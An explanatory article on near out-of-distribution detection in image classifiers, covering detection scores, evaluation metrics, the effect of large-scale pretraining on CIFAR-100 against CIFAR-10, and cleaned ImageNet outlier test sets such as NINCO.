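# Large-scale pretraining and the detection of closely related unfamiliar classes (near out-of-distribution detection)

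## What near out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

An image classifier gives every image a label from a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in 100 categories, will give a photograph of a dog one of those 100 labels, although none of them is for dogs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of distinguishing inputs that belong to a class on the list from inputs that don't, so that the system can flag the latter. The classes on the list are the in-distribution (ID) classes. Any other class is an outlier class, even if the network was trained on images of it at an earlier stage.

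Near-OOD detection is the task of detecting inputs from outlier classes that closely resemble the in-distribution (ID) classes. It remained the hard part of OOD detection until 2021, when researchers showed that networks pretrained on very large general datasets made far fewer mistakes on the standard test. This improvement may reflect progress on the problem, or only that the networks had seen a wider range of data during pretraining.

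Detecting unfamiliar input matters for safety because classifiers often "fail silently" (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*), confidently labelling an input when none of their labels is correct. A system that recognises such input can pass it to a person instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a diagnostic model facing an unknown disease and a self-driving car facing an unknown road scene.

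### Near and far outliers, new classes and new appearances

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives one example of each kind of outlier for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset are far-OOD, since nothing among the mammals, flowers, trees and household devices of CIFAR-100 looks like a digit. CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) is in CIFAR-100, but several have close relatives there. For example, CIFAR-100 has wolves and foxes, which are similar to dogs, and pickup trucks, which are similar to the larger trucks in CIFAR-10.

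Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) introduced the distinction between near and far outliers in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also argued that deployed systems mostly have to handle near outliers. For example, a medical system will often process data from a patient with an unusual combination of conditions, while a completely broken sensor is rarer and easier to notice.

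Nearness is a matter of degree, and Winkens and colleagues proposed measuring it with the confusion log probability. They train five classifiers on the ID and outlier classes together, with every class labelled, and then test them on new images of the outliers. The confusion log probability is the logarithm of the average probability that these classifiers assign to the ID classes. An average of 20% gives a value of about −1.6, and an average of 0.1% gives about −6.9. A high value therefore means that even a network trained on the outliers confuses them with the ID classes. When CIFAR-10 supplies the ID classes and CIFAR-100 the outliers, leopards are near, because CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs, while oak trees and oranges are far. A "near-OOD benchmark" therefore usually averages over classes that differ considerably in difficulty.

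A second distinction is between new classes and new appearances. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard kinds of shift, semantic and covariate. Near-OOD detection deals with semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a class outside the classifier's list. If a cat-or-dog classifier receives an airplane, for example, no label it can return is right. In a covariate shift, the class stays the same but its appearance changes, as from handwritten characters to typed ones or from photographs to cartoons. A right label still exists, and one would normally want the classifier to find it.

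Real test sets do not always separate differences in content from differences in how the images were prepared. SVHN images differ from CIFAR images in what they show and in how they are framed and cropped, and a detector can use either difference. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the same larger collection of tiny photographs, so a detector has fewer differences in preparation to use. This is one reason the pair became the usual near-OOD test.

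Two related tasks have similar names. Misclassification detection means finding ID inputs that the classifier labels incorrectly, such as a wolf labelled as a fox. Open-set recognition means rejecting inputs from unknown classes while also classifying those from known classes correctly, and much of the early work on near outliers was called open-set recognition.

### From an image to a familiarity score

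Almost every detector computes a single score for each input, high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones, and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. The methods differ in how they compute the score.

A classification network offers two convenient places to look. Its last layer but one produces the features, a long vector that represents the image. The final layer turns the features into logits, one raw number aₖ for each class k, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

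pₖ = exp(aₖ) / (the sum of exp(aⱼ) over all classes j)

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ

This baseline assumes that a classifier will give most of the probability to one label when the input is of a kind it was trained on, and will spread the probability across labels when it is not. The top probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. But detection only requires ranking inputs, and the top probability does tend to be lower for outliers than for ID images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called the baseline nontrivial to surpass, and Li and colleagues, who severely criticize the whole approach,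 still rated it as highly competitive in 2025.

Max-Logit skips the softmax and takes the largest raw output:

MaxLogit(x) = maxₖ aₖ

The two scores can rank the same images in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image logits of 10, 10 and 0. The evidence for two of the classes is equally strong, so the probabilities are about 50%, 50% and 0%, and MSP is 50%. A second image has logits of 3, 0 and 0. The evidence for any class is weak, but one class is ahead, and MSP is 91%. MSP therefore rates the second image as more familiar, while Max-Logit rates the first as more familiar, with a score of 10 against 3. When a classifier has many classes and many of them are similar, images often have strong evidence for more than one class. This is roughly why *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommended the raw logit as the baseline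 for large problems, since it does not depend on how many classes share the probability. However, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares Max-Logit with a softmax score for models that match images to class names, and argues that the softmax score is generally better in that setting because its denominator uses the logits of all the classes.

The Mahalanobis score is computed from the features instead. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. They justify this on the grounds that a classifier built on such distributions gives probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The procedure has four steps.

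1. Average the features of the training images in each class k, which gives a class mean μₖ.
2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, from the deviations of the training images from their own class means. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.
3. For a new input with features z, compute its distance to every class: MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).
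4. Take the smallest of these distances. The familiarity score is its negative, −minₖ MDₖ(z).

To see what the covariance does, suppose a network has only two features and two classes, wolf with mean (0, 0) and bus with mean (10, 0). Within each class, the features vary independently, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 0.25. Each squared deviation is then divided by the variance of its feature.

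Image A has features (4, 0). Its distance to wolf is 4²/4 = 4 and its distance to bus is 6²/4 = 9, so the smallest distance is 4. Image B has features (0, 2). Its distance to wolf is 2²/0.25 = 16 and its distance to bus is 10²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 41, so the smallest is 16. B is closer to wolf than A is in Euclidean distance (2 against 4), but its Mahalanobis distance is much larger because members of either class almost never differ that much from their class mean in the second feature. A threshold of 9 would accept A and flag B.

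Two variants are common. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) introduces relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts from each MDₖ the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training image and assumes nothing about the shape of the classes.

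### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers mostly report two figures. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen outlier. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two outliers score 0.6 and 0.3. The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't directly measure how a deployed system performs at the threshold it uses.

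FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. "Positive" here means "familiar", so a false positive is an accepted outlier, rather than the false alarm most people would expect. Some papers instead report the share of outliers caught at that threshold. Lee and colleagues report 96.42% for house numbers against CIFAR-10, which is an FPR95 of 3.58%.

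AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, *RankOOD* (2025) reports a near-OOD AUROC of 80.27% for MSP, which sounds respectable, but an FPR95 of 54.80%, so the detector accepts more than half of the outliers as ID. Two detectors can also be close on one measure and far apart on the other. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, relative Mahalanobis distance beats MSP in the same comparison by less than 2 points in AUROC but by more than 9 points in FPR95.

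Neither figure depends on how common outliers are, and in practice a great deal depends on that. Imagine a detector with an FPR95 of 30% that receives 10,000 ID inputs and 100 outliers:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ID inputs | 500 | 9,500 |
| 100 outliers | 70 | 30 |

The detector raises 570 alarms, of which 70, or about 12%, are correct. Someone has to check about eight flagged inputs for each real outlier found, and the detector still misses 30 outliers. If there were 10,000 outliers instead of 100, 7,000 of its 7,500 alarms would be correct, or about 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 about this dependence on how common outliers are, and reported precision, the share of alarms that are correct, alongside AUROC. Most later comparisons still emphasize AUROC, but a rise from 90% to 95% is little guide to the workload in a clinic where one in a hundred cases is unfamiliar.

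### Where near-OOD detection stood before 2021

By 2020 researchers had nearly solved the far-OOD benchmarks. In *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) reported an AUROC of 99.8% for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Fort and colleagues put the best results for telling CIFAR-100 images from house numbers at close to 99%.

CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was another matter. The best figure, about 85%, also came from Zhang and colleagues. Their hybrid model sends an image through one shared network and from there into two branches. One branch classifies. The other, a type of generative network called a flow, estimates how probable such features are among the training images, and the system rejects an image if that probability is too low. The two branches learn together, so the features have to serve both. Simpler scores on networks without any pretraining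 did worse:

| Method, CIFAR-100 (ID) against CIFAR-10 (outliers) | AUROC | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.9% | Ren and colleagues |
| Outlier exposure | 75.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.1% | Ren and colleagues |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 81.0% | Ren and colleagues |
| Hybrid model | 85.6% | Zhang and colleagues |

Zhang and colleagues took the figure for outlier exposure, which gives the detector examples of outliers in advance, from the method's inventors. The rows come from different networks, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful, but the gap between these results and the far-OOD results is clear. With an AUROC of 85.6%, the best method ranked about one pair in seven the wrong way round, compared with roughly one in a hundred for house numbers.

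Results also depend on which dataset is treated as ID. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the hybrid model reached 95.1%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the reverse test was harder because it has more ID classes. This is plausible, since a hundred classes leave less empty space for outliers to occupy.

Near outliers were hard to detect partly because, as Winkens and colleagues point out, training on labels rewards a network only for learning features that separate the labelled classes. In their toy case, points have two coordinates, and the first alone separates two classes. A network trained on the labels can ignore the second coordinate, and then no score computed from its features can detect a point that is unusual only in that coordinate. Li and colleagues produced the same failure with photographs. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes,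 cats and trucks, and used dogs as outliers. The training did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score achieved an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Ren and colleagues also found that Mahalanobis distance can work poorly even when the useful features are present. They split the distance for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 into its directions in feature space. Outliers lay clearly further out than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but the two groups looked alike in the rest. Because the distance sums over every direction, the many uninformative terms obscured the informative ones. Subtracting the class-blind distance cancels most of these uninformative terms, which produces the 6-point gain of relative Mahalanobis distance in the table. The subtraction corrects the score but does not change the features, which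 may be why the method ends up only about a point above plain MSP.

### Pretraining, and what it means for a class to be familiar

If the weakness arises because the network learned features that are too narrow from a short list of labels, pretraining is an obvious remedy. The network first learns from a large general dataset, and its developers then either fine-tune it (train it further on the ID classes) or use it frozen, without further training.

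The pretraining can take several forms:

- Supervised pretraining uses human labels. ImageNet-21k, a collection of photographs in about 21,000 categories, is the usual source.
- Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels. In the contrastive version that Winkens and colleagues adopted, the network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of one photograph (cropped, say, or with shifted colours) and different features to different photographs. It therefore has a reason to register whatever makes an image distinct, even from others of its own class.
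- Image-text pretraining uses captions. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, and it can score how well an image fits any piece of text.

In 2021, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) after supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from about 85% to 96%.

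Interpreting a jump like that requires care with the word "familiar", which can mean that a class is on the label list, that images of it are in the fine-tuning data, or that images of it are in the pretraining data. These hardly differ for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, because the label list covers all the training data. With pretraining, they can differ. CIFAR-100 has no dog class and no pictures of dogs, but ImageNet-21k has a great many. Outlier exposure can add dogs to the fine-tuning data while keeping them off the label list. Zero-shot detection relies on a pretrained model and class names alone, so a class can be put on the list without supplying any training images of it. The definition of an outlier depends only on the list, so a dog remains an outlier in all these cases, however much the network has learned about dogs. Lu and colleagues note that the definition of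 OOD is evolving under large pretrained models.

This leaves two readings of the gains since 2021.

One view is that scale makes near out-of-distribution detection easier. Larger models and datasets produce richer general features, with finer distinctions of shape, texture and structure. These features help separate any new class from the ID classes, even if no pretraining image showed that class. If that is right, AUROC on outlier classes absent from pretraining should rise as models and datasets grow, at about the same pace as on the ordinary benchmarks.

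On the other reading, scale makes more classes familiar to the network. The network separates dogs from wolves because it has already learned about dogs, even though they are not on the label list. Detection should then improve for classes that are added to the pretraining data. For classes still outside those data, it should stay close to where it was before 2021, however large the model. Larger datasets would reduce the number of such classes without making the remaining ones easier to detect.

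A mixture of these explanations is possible, and even likely. General features might help everywhere, but most where the pretraining data are dense. A fair test also has to account for the fact that the classes missing from a huge dataset tend to be rare, specialised or finely divided, and would be hard to tell apart in any case. A low score on them does not by itself show that absence from pretraining was the cause.

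Li and colleagues raise an objection that applies to both readings. The usual scores measure whether features are atypical or whether the classifier is uncertain between labels, and neither is the same as belonging to no class on the list. Li and colleagues include larger models and more data among the remedies that do not fix this mismatch. Their argument gives a reason to expect some errors to remain at any scale, but it does not establish how many, and the error rate could keep falling even if the mismatch persists.

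The standard benchmark cannot distinguish between the readings because all ten CIFAR-10 classes are everyday animals and vehicles, and any general collection of millions of photographs will contain them all.

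## A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, tested on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

Research on scale and near-OOD detection starts with the 2021 results of Fort and colleagues. Larger models have since scored higher, but the results are still useful because Fort and colleagues ran the same test on several pretrained networks, which gives some evidence about what produced the increase from 85% to 96%.

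Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika had already tested pretraining in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). They pretrained a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) on a shrunken copy of the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 and scored images with MSP. Over eight sets of outliers, the average AUROC was 83.1%, against 69.4% for a network without pretraining. But most of that gain came from two kinds of random noise, where AUROC rose from around 50% to over 96%. With CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, AUROC was 75.5% without pretraining and 75.3% with it.

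The evidence from text was more encouraging. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found that pretrained transformers detected unfamiliar text better than earlier kinds of language model, many of which often did worse than chance. They also found that larger models were not necessarily more robust.

### The experiment

The main network in the 2021 experiment was ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds information about its position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The final value of the class token represents the whole image. In each layer, the vectors exchange information through an operation called attention:

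Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The queries Q, keys K and values V are learned transformations of the vectors, and d is the length of each query or key. The product QKᵀ compares every patch with every other patch, and the softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to 1. Each patch then receives the weighted average of the values. Distant parts of an image can therefore affect each other from the first layer, whereas the early layers of a convolutional network mostly combine neighbouring regions.

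The procedure had four steps.

1. Fort and colleagues took a public copy of the network after supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k.
2. They fine-tuned all its layers to classify CIFAR-100.
3. They ran the CIFAR-100 training images through the fine-tuned network, recorded the features just before the final layer, and computed the 100 class means and the shared covariance.
4. They ran the test images of both datasets through the network and scored each image by Mahalanobis distance and by MSP.

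ViT-B/16 reached an AUROC of 95.53% with Mahalanobis distance and 91.89% with MSP. A hybrid that passes the image through a convolutional network before the transformer reached 96.23%, the source of the usual 96% figure. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the hybrid misranked about one pair in 27, compared with one in seven for the best earlier method. It scored 97.80% on house numbers, which are far outliers, so the gap between near and far outliers almost closed.

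The hybrid had a high AUROC but still made many errors at a strict threshold. Fort and colleagues define FPR95 with the roles of ID images and outliers reversed, as the share of ID images that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the outliers. This share was 18.73% with Mahalanobis distance, or 1,873 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, and 37.73% with MSP.

### The human estimate

To see how hard the task is, Fort and colleagues tried it themselves. Their program showed 20 random images at a time from the two test sets, and the person clicked on every image that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three sessions in April 2021 covered 3,780 images and gave an average AUROC of 95.90%.

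The person and the network did different tasks, so their similar scores don't show that the network matched human performance. The person knew the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and only had to look for those, whereas the network knew the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and had no information during fine-tuning about which outliers to expect. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the task is easier for people and do not present 96% as the best a person could do.

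The clicks also gave only yes-or-no answers, so the AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images that the person selected and the share of CIFAR-100 images that the person did not select. Someone who rated their confidence for each image on a scale might have scored higher.

A closer comparison is with the ViT-B/16 that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It also had ten classes to accept, and it reached 98.42%. But it was trained on 50,000 labelled images, which show what each class includes (many vans count as automobiles, for example), while the person had only the class names. The human figure is therefore a rough indication of difficulty, not an upper limit on performance.

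### The same pretraining in other networks

Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned two other kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet-21k. BiT (Big Transfer) is a family of ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention.

| Network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
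|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT ResNet-101x3 | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 hybrid | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |
| ViT-L/16 (larger) | 94.73% | 97.98% | 94.28% |
| Ensemble of ViTs | not given | 98.11% | 95.15% |

The smaller BiT model did worse than the 85.6% that Zhang and colleagues reached without pretraining. The larger one, which is deeper and three times as wide, classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than ViT-B/16 did but ranked more than twice as many pairs wrongly. Greater size did not consistently help BiT, since with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset the larger model scored 94.55% and the smaller one 95.52%.

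The vision transformers that classified more accurately also detected unfamiliar classes better. A copy of ViT-B/16 that Fort and colleagues stopped early in fine-tuning had an accuracy of 88.71% and an AUROC of 93.05%, and the larger ViT-L/16 scored higher on both. This fits both explanations of the gains, because a larger network may have better general features and may also retain more of what it learned about dogs and trucks.

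The BiT results count against a simple version of the familiarity reading. All these networks were pretrained on the same data, which included the outlier classes. If that exposure were enough, BiT should have gained about as much as ViT. The flat result from 2019 is similar evidence, since Hendrycks and colleagues counted 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 in the 1,000-class ImageNet. What a network learns about a class in pretraining helps only if it remains usable in the features after fine-tuning, and the networks seem to differ greatly in how much of it does.

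It is less clear why the models differ. Fort and colleagues suggest that the architecture may explain the gap and that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim for transformers in *OODformer*. They fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers in much the same way and reached 96.1% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, compared with 73.7% for a ResNet. In their view, attention gathers an object's attributes from across the image, and an outlier stands out because some of those attributes are missing or wrong.

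MLP-Mixer has no attention, yet it scored within a quarter of a point of ViT-B/16, which casts some doubt on this explanation. It does combine information from the whole image, so global context could still matter, but attention does not seem necessary.

*OODformer* also has a more careful comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the outliers:

| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC |
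|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 97.1% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | ImageNet | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| DeiT-Small | ImageNet | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 98.6% | 98.6% |

DeiT is a version of the vision transformer that needs less pretraining data. DeiT-Small and ResNet-101, both pretrained on ImageNet, had similar accuracy, but DeiT-Small's AUROC was 6.5 points higher. Pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUROC by only 2.4 points, and that may overstate its effect, because Koner and colleagues enlarged the images sevenfold for the pretrained ResNets and report that the enlargement itself improved detection.

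These comparisons still don't isolate the architecture, because the training recipe also changes: DeiT uses stronger data augmentation (more random alterations of the training images) than ViT. Later work suggests that the recipe matters. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network whose training recipe and design choices are very close to those of transformers, according to *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022). In tests on microscope images of tissue, *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) found that a ConvNeXt model beat ViT-B/16 on most measures and was well ahead of ResNet-50. BiT's weakness may therefore come from ResNets and how they were trained, rather than from convolutional networks in general.

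Part of the gap may also come from the detector. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that, in many networks, the Mahalanobis score depends strongly on the length of the feature vector, so an outlier can look familiar just because its vector is short. Rescaling all vectors to the same length improves detection in such networks, but one well-known family of vision transformers works well without it. Mahalanobis distance may therefore have suited ViT better than BiT. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger BiT was also 8 points behind ViT-B/16 on MSP, which does not use distances.

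### Pretraining without labels

Some of ImageNet-21k's labels name classes that serve as outliers in this test, so Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 that had been pretrained without labels, using a method called DINO.

DINO trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student receives large and small crops of an image, the teacher receives only the large ones, and the student learns to give the same output for its crops as the teacher gives for other crops of that image. The teacher has no training signal of its own. After each step, its weights θₜ move slightly towards the student's weights θₛ:

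θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ

The value of λ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1, so the teacher changes slowly. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent both copies from converging to the same output for every image.

After fine-tuning, the DINO network had an accuracy of 88.95% on CIFAR-100. To make the comparison fair, Fort and colleagues compared it with the supervised ViT-B/16 that they had stopped early, at 88.71% accuracy. With Mahalanobis distance, the DINO network reached an AUROC of 88.78% and the supervised network 93.05%. With MSP, the DINO network reached 81.25% and the supervised network 88.82%.

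Fort and colleagues attribute this difference to supervision, which would be reasonable if the two networks had learned from the same images, but they probably did not. Fort and colleagues describe the DINO network as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whereas *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, gives the training data as "the ImageNet dataset". That name normally means the version with 1,000 classes. If it does here, the DINO network lacked both the labels and most of the classes, and the 4.3-point gap reflects both differences.

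Even so, the DINO network, which had no dog or truck labels before fine-tuning, beat the best result without pretraining by about 3 points. Pretraining can therefore bring some improvement without labels for the outlier classes. That improvement may still depend on images of those classes, since ordinary ImageNet also contains many dogs and trucks.

More recently, *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) found that the kind of pretraining strongly affects both overall performance and which detection score works best.

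### A few images of each outlier class

The highest figures in the paper come from few-shot outlier exposure. In ordinary outlier exposure, researchers use a large collection of outliers to train the network to spread its probability evenly over the in-distribution classes when given an outlier. Fort and colleagues instead assumed that a developer has only a few images from each outlier class.

They kept the hybrid network fixed and trained a new linear classifier on its features, with 110 outputs instead of 100, one for each CIFAR-100 class and one for each CIFAR-10 class. There were far more ID images than outliers, so they repeated each outlier image by this factor:

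(number of ID images / number of outlier images) × (number of outlier classes / number of ID classes)

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. With one image from each of the ten outlier classes, the factor is (50,000 / 10) × (10 / 100) = 500. Each outlier image then appears 500 times for every pass through the ID data, matching the 500 images in each ID class.

The familiarity score is the sum of the probabilities of the 100 ID classes. Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a wolf 48% for wolf, 46% for fox and 6% for dog. The summed score is 94%, but MSP is only 48% because the probability is split between two ID classes. A picture of a dog might get 20% for wolf, 10% for fox and 70% for dog. Its summed score is 30%, so the detector can flag it. With MSP over all 110 classes, the dog would score 70% and appear more familiar than the wolf.

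Fort and colleagues tested this with the hybrid network both before and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100:

| Images per outlier class | AUROC without fine-tuning | AUROC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.73% | 98.70% |
| 2 | 92.94% | 99.02% |
| 3 | 93.25% | 99.16% |
| 10 | 95.73% | 99.46% |
| 100 | 97.70% | 99.67% |

Ten outlier images, one per CIFAR-10 class, cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%. One image per class can help this much only if the features already place most images of a class, such as dogs, close together and away from the in-distribution classes. The new classifier can then learn from a single dog image which region of feature space to treat as unfamiliar.

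Fine-tuning contributed at least as much as the extra images. Without it, ten outlier images per class gave 95.73%, slightly less than the fine-tuned hybrid with no outlier images. Fort and colleagues illustrate the reason with a two-dimensional plot of sunflowers, turtles and automobiles. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained ViT separated the three groups, but its Mahalanobis scores did not clearly mark the automobiles as outliers. After fine-tuning, the in-distribution sunflowers and turtles formed tight clusters, and the automobiles lay far outside them.

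This suggests that pretraining gives the model features it would not need just to predict the CIFAR-100 labels, and that fine-tuning then reduces the variation within each ID class without necessarily erasing the differences between ID classes and outliers. Fort and colleagues similarly suggest that large-scale pretraining makes a classifier less likely to rely on shortcuts, which are cues that happen to be enough to predict the training labels.

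However, the test outliers in the results above 98% came from the same ten classes as the example images, so these results do not measure detection of unforeseen classes. The developer had to know in advance which classes would appear. That knowledge can be realistic, as when a deployed system repeatedly receives images of the same few unfamiliar objects and its developers add them to the training data. A variant for CLIP needed only the names of the outlier classes. A test of unforeseen outliers would, for example, supply images of dogs and trucks and then measure detection of frogs and ships.

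### Missing controls

Summaries of the experiment usually compare Zhang and colleagues' hybrid model with a pretrained vision transformer, but the two differ in architecture, pretraining data and detection score. An obvious control would be the same ViT-B/16 trained only on CIFAR-100 and evaluated with the same scores. Neither Fort and colleagues nor Koner and colleagues report this control, and Koner and colleagues regard large-scale pretraining as a precondition for most transformers. A vision transformer trained from scratch would probably classify CIFAR-100 badly, so researchers would also have to separate the effect of pretraining on detection from its effect on accuracy, as Fort and colleagues tried to do for DINO.

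A second control would test the two readings more directly by pretraining the same network on ImageNet-21k twice, once with all the classes and once without those related to CIFAR-10. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues made this comparison with the smaller ImageNet to study resistance to images that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier. Removing the 153 related classes lowered accuracy on such images by only about 1 point, so this benefit of pretraining hardly depended on having seen similar classes. They did not report the same test for detecting CIFAR outliers, where the result could be different.

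The small number of outlier classes is another limitation. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, enough to measure the average for its ten classes precisely, but ten classes are a small sample of possible outliers. Because the classes are equal in size, the overall AUROC is the plain average of the ten per-class AUROCs. A value of 96.23% could mean about 96% for every class, or 99.5% for eight classes and 83% for the other two.

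The errors that Fort and colleagues show suggest that some outlier classes are harder to detect than others. Apart from a few mislabelled pictures, the outliers hardest to distinguish from ID images were automobiles and trucks, which the network placed among the buses and streetcars of CIFAR-100. Their separate experiment on bacterial DNA had 60 outlier classes, enough to plot detection against genetic distance. Ten image classes are too few to estimate well how detection depends on resemblance to the ID classes, let alone to separate that from the effect of how often each class appeared in pretraining.

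## Hundreds of vision transformers on cleaned ImageNet tests

Results on CIFAR don't always carry over to larger problems. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 detection methods and found that their ranking changed from one dataset to another. On near outliers, nearest-neighbour distance beat MSP when CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset (an AUROC of 90.64% against 88.03%) but lost to it on ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet (71.10% against 76.02%). The gains from pretraining therefore needed checking on ImageNet-1k too, which first required test sets of genuine outliers.

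### ID objects in the outlier images

The thousand classes in ImageNet-1k cover much of what people photograph, so images that contain none of them are hard to find. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each commonly used test set and counted those showing an object from an ImageNet-1k class.

| Outlier test set | Contents | Images with an ID object |
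|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21k classes close to the ID classes | 41.6% |
| Textures | Patterned objects and surfaces | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21k images that fooled a classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | General photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Plant species | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping class lists. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet-1k has one for hay. Others come from what an individual photograph happens to show, such as a plate next to a table knife, or a "striped" texture that is a zebra.

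Contamination on this scale makes the scores hard to interpret. A perfect detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would also accept about 95% of the ID images hidden in Places, giving it an FPR95 of roughly 57%. Contamination also penalises better models more. One "outlier" photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background, and orange is an ImageNet-1k class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, while a weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected it. The test counts the transformer's result as an error and the ResNet-50's as a success.

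When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, the FPR95 of a vision transformer improved by 25.6% with MSP and by 33.2% with Mahalanobis distance. The old test had therefore understated the performance of both methods, especially Mahalanobis distance, the better of the two.

### NINCO and its unit tests

Their replacement is NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 outlier classes. The three researchers inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five guesses on the screen to remind them of the 1,000 ID classes. They were strict about borderline species. Northern elephant seals count as outliers because ImageNet-1k has only sea lions, which, unlike elephant seals, have ears. Sumatran orangutans don't count because "orangutan" is one of the names of an ImageNet-1k class.

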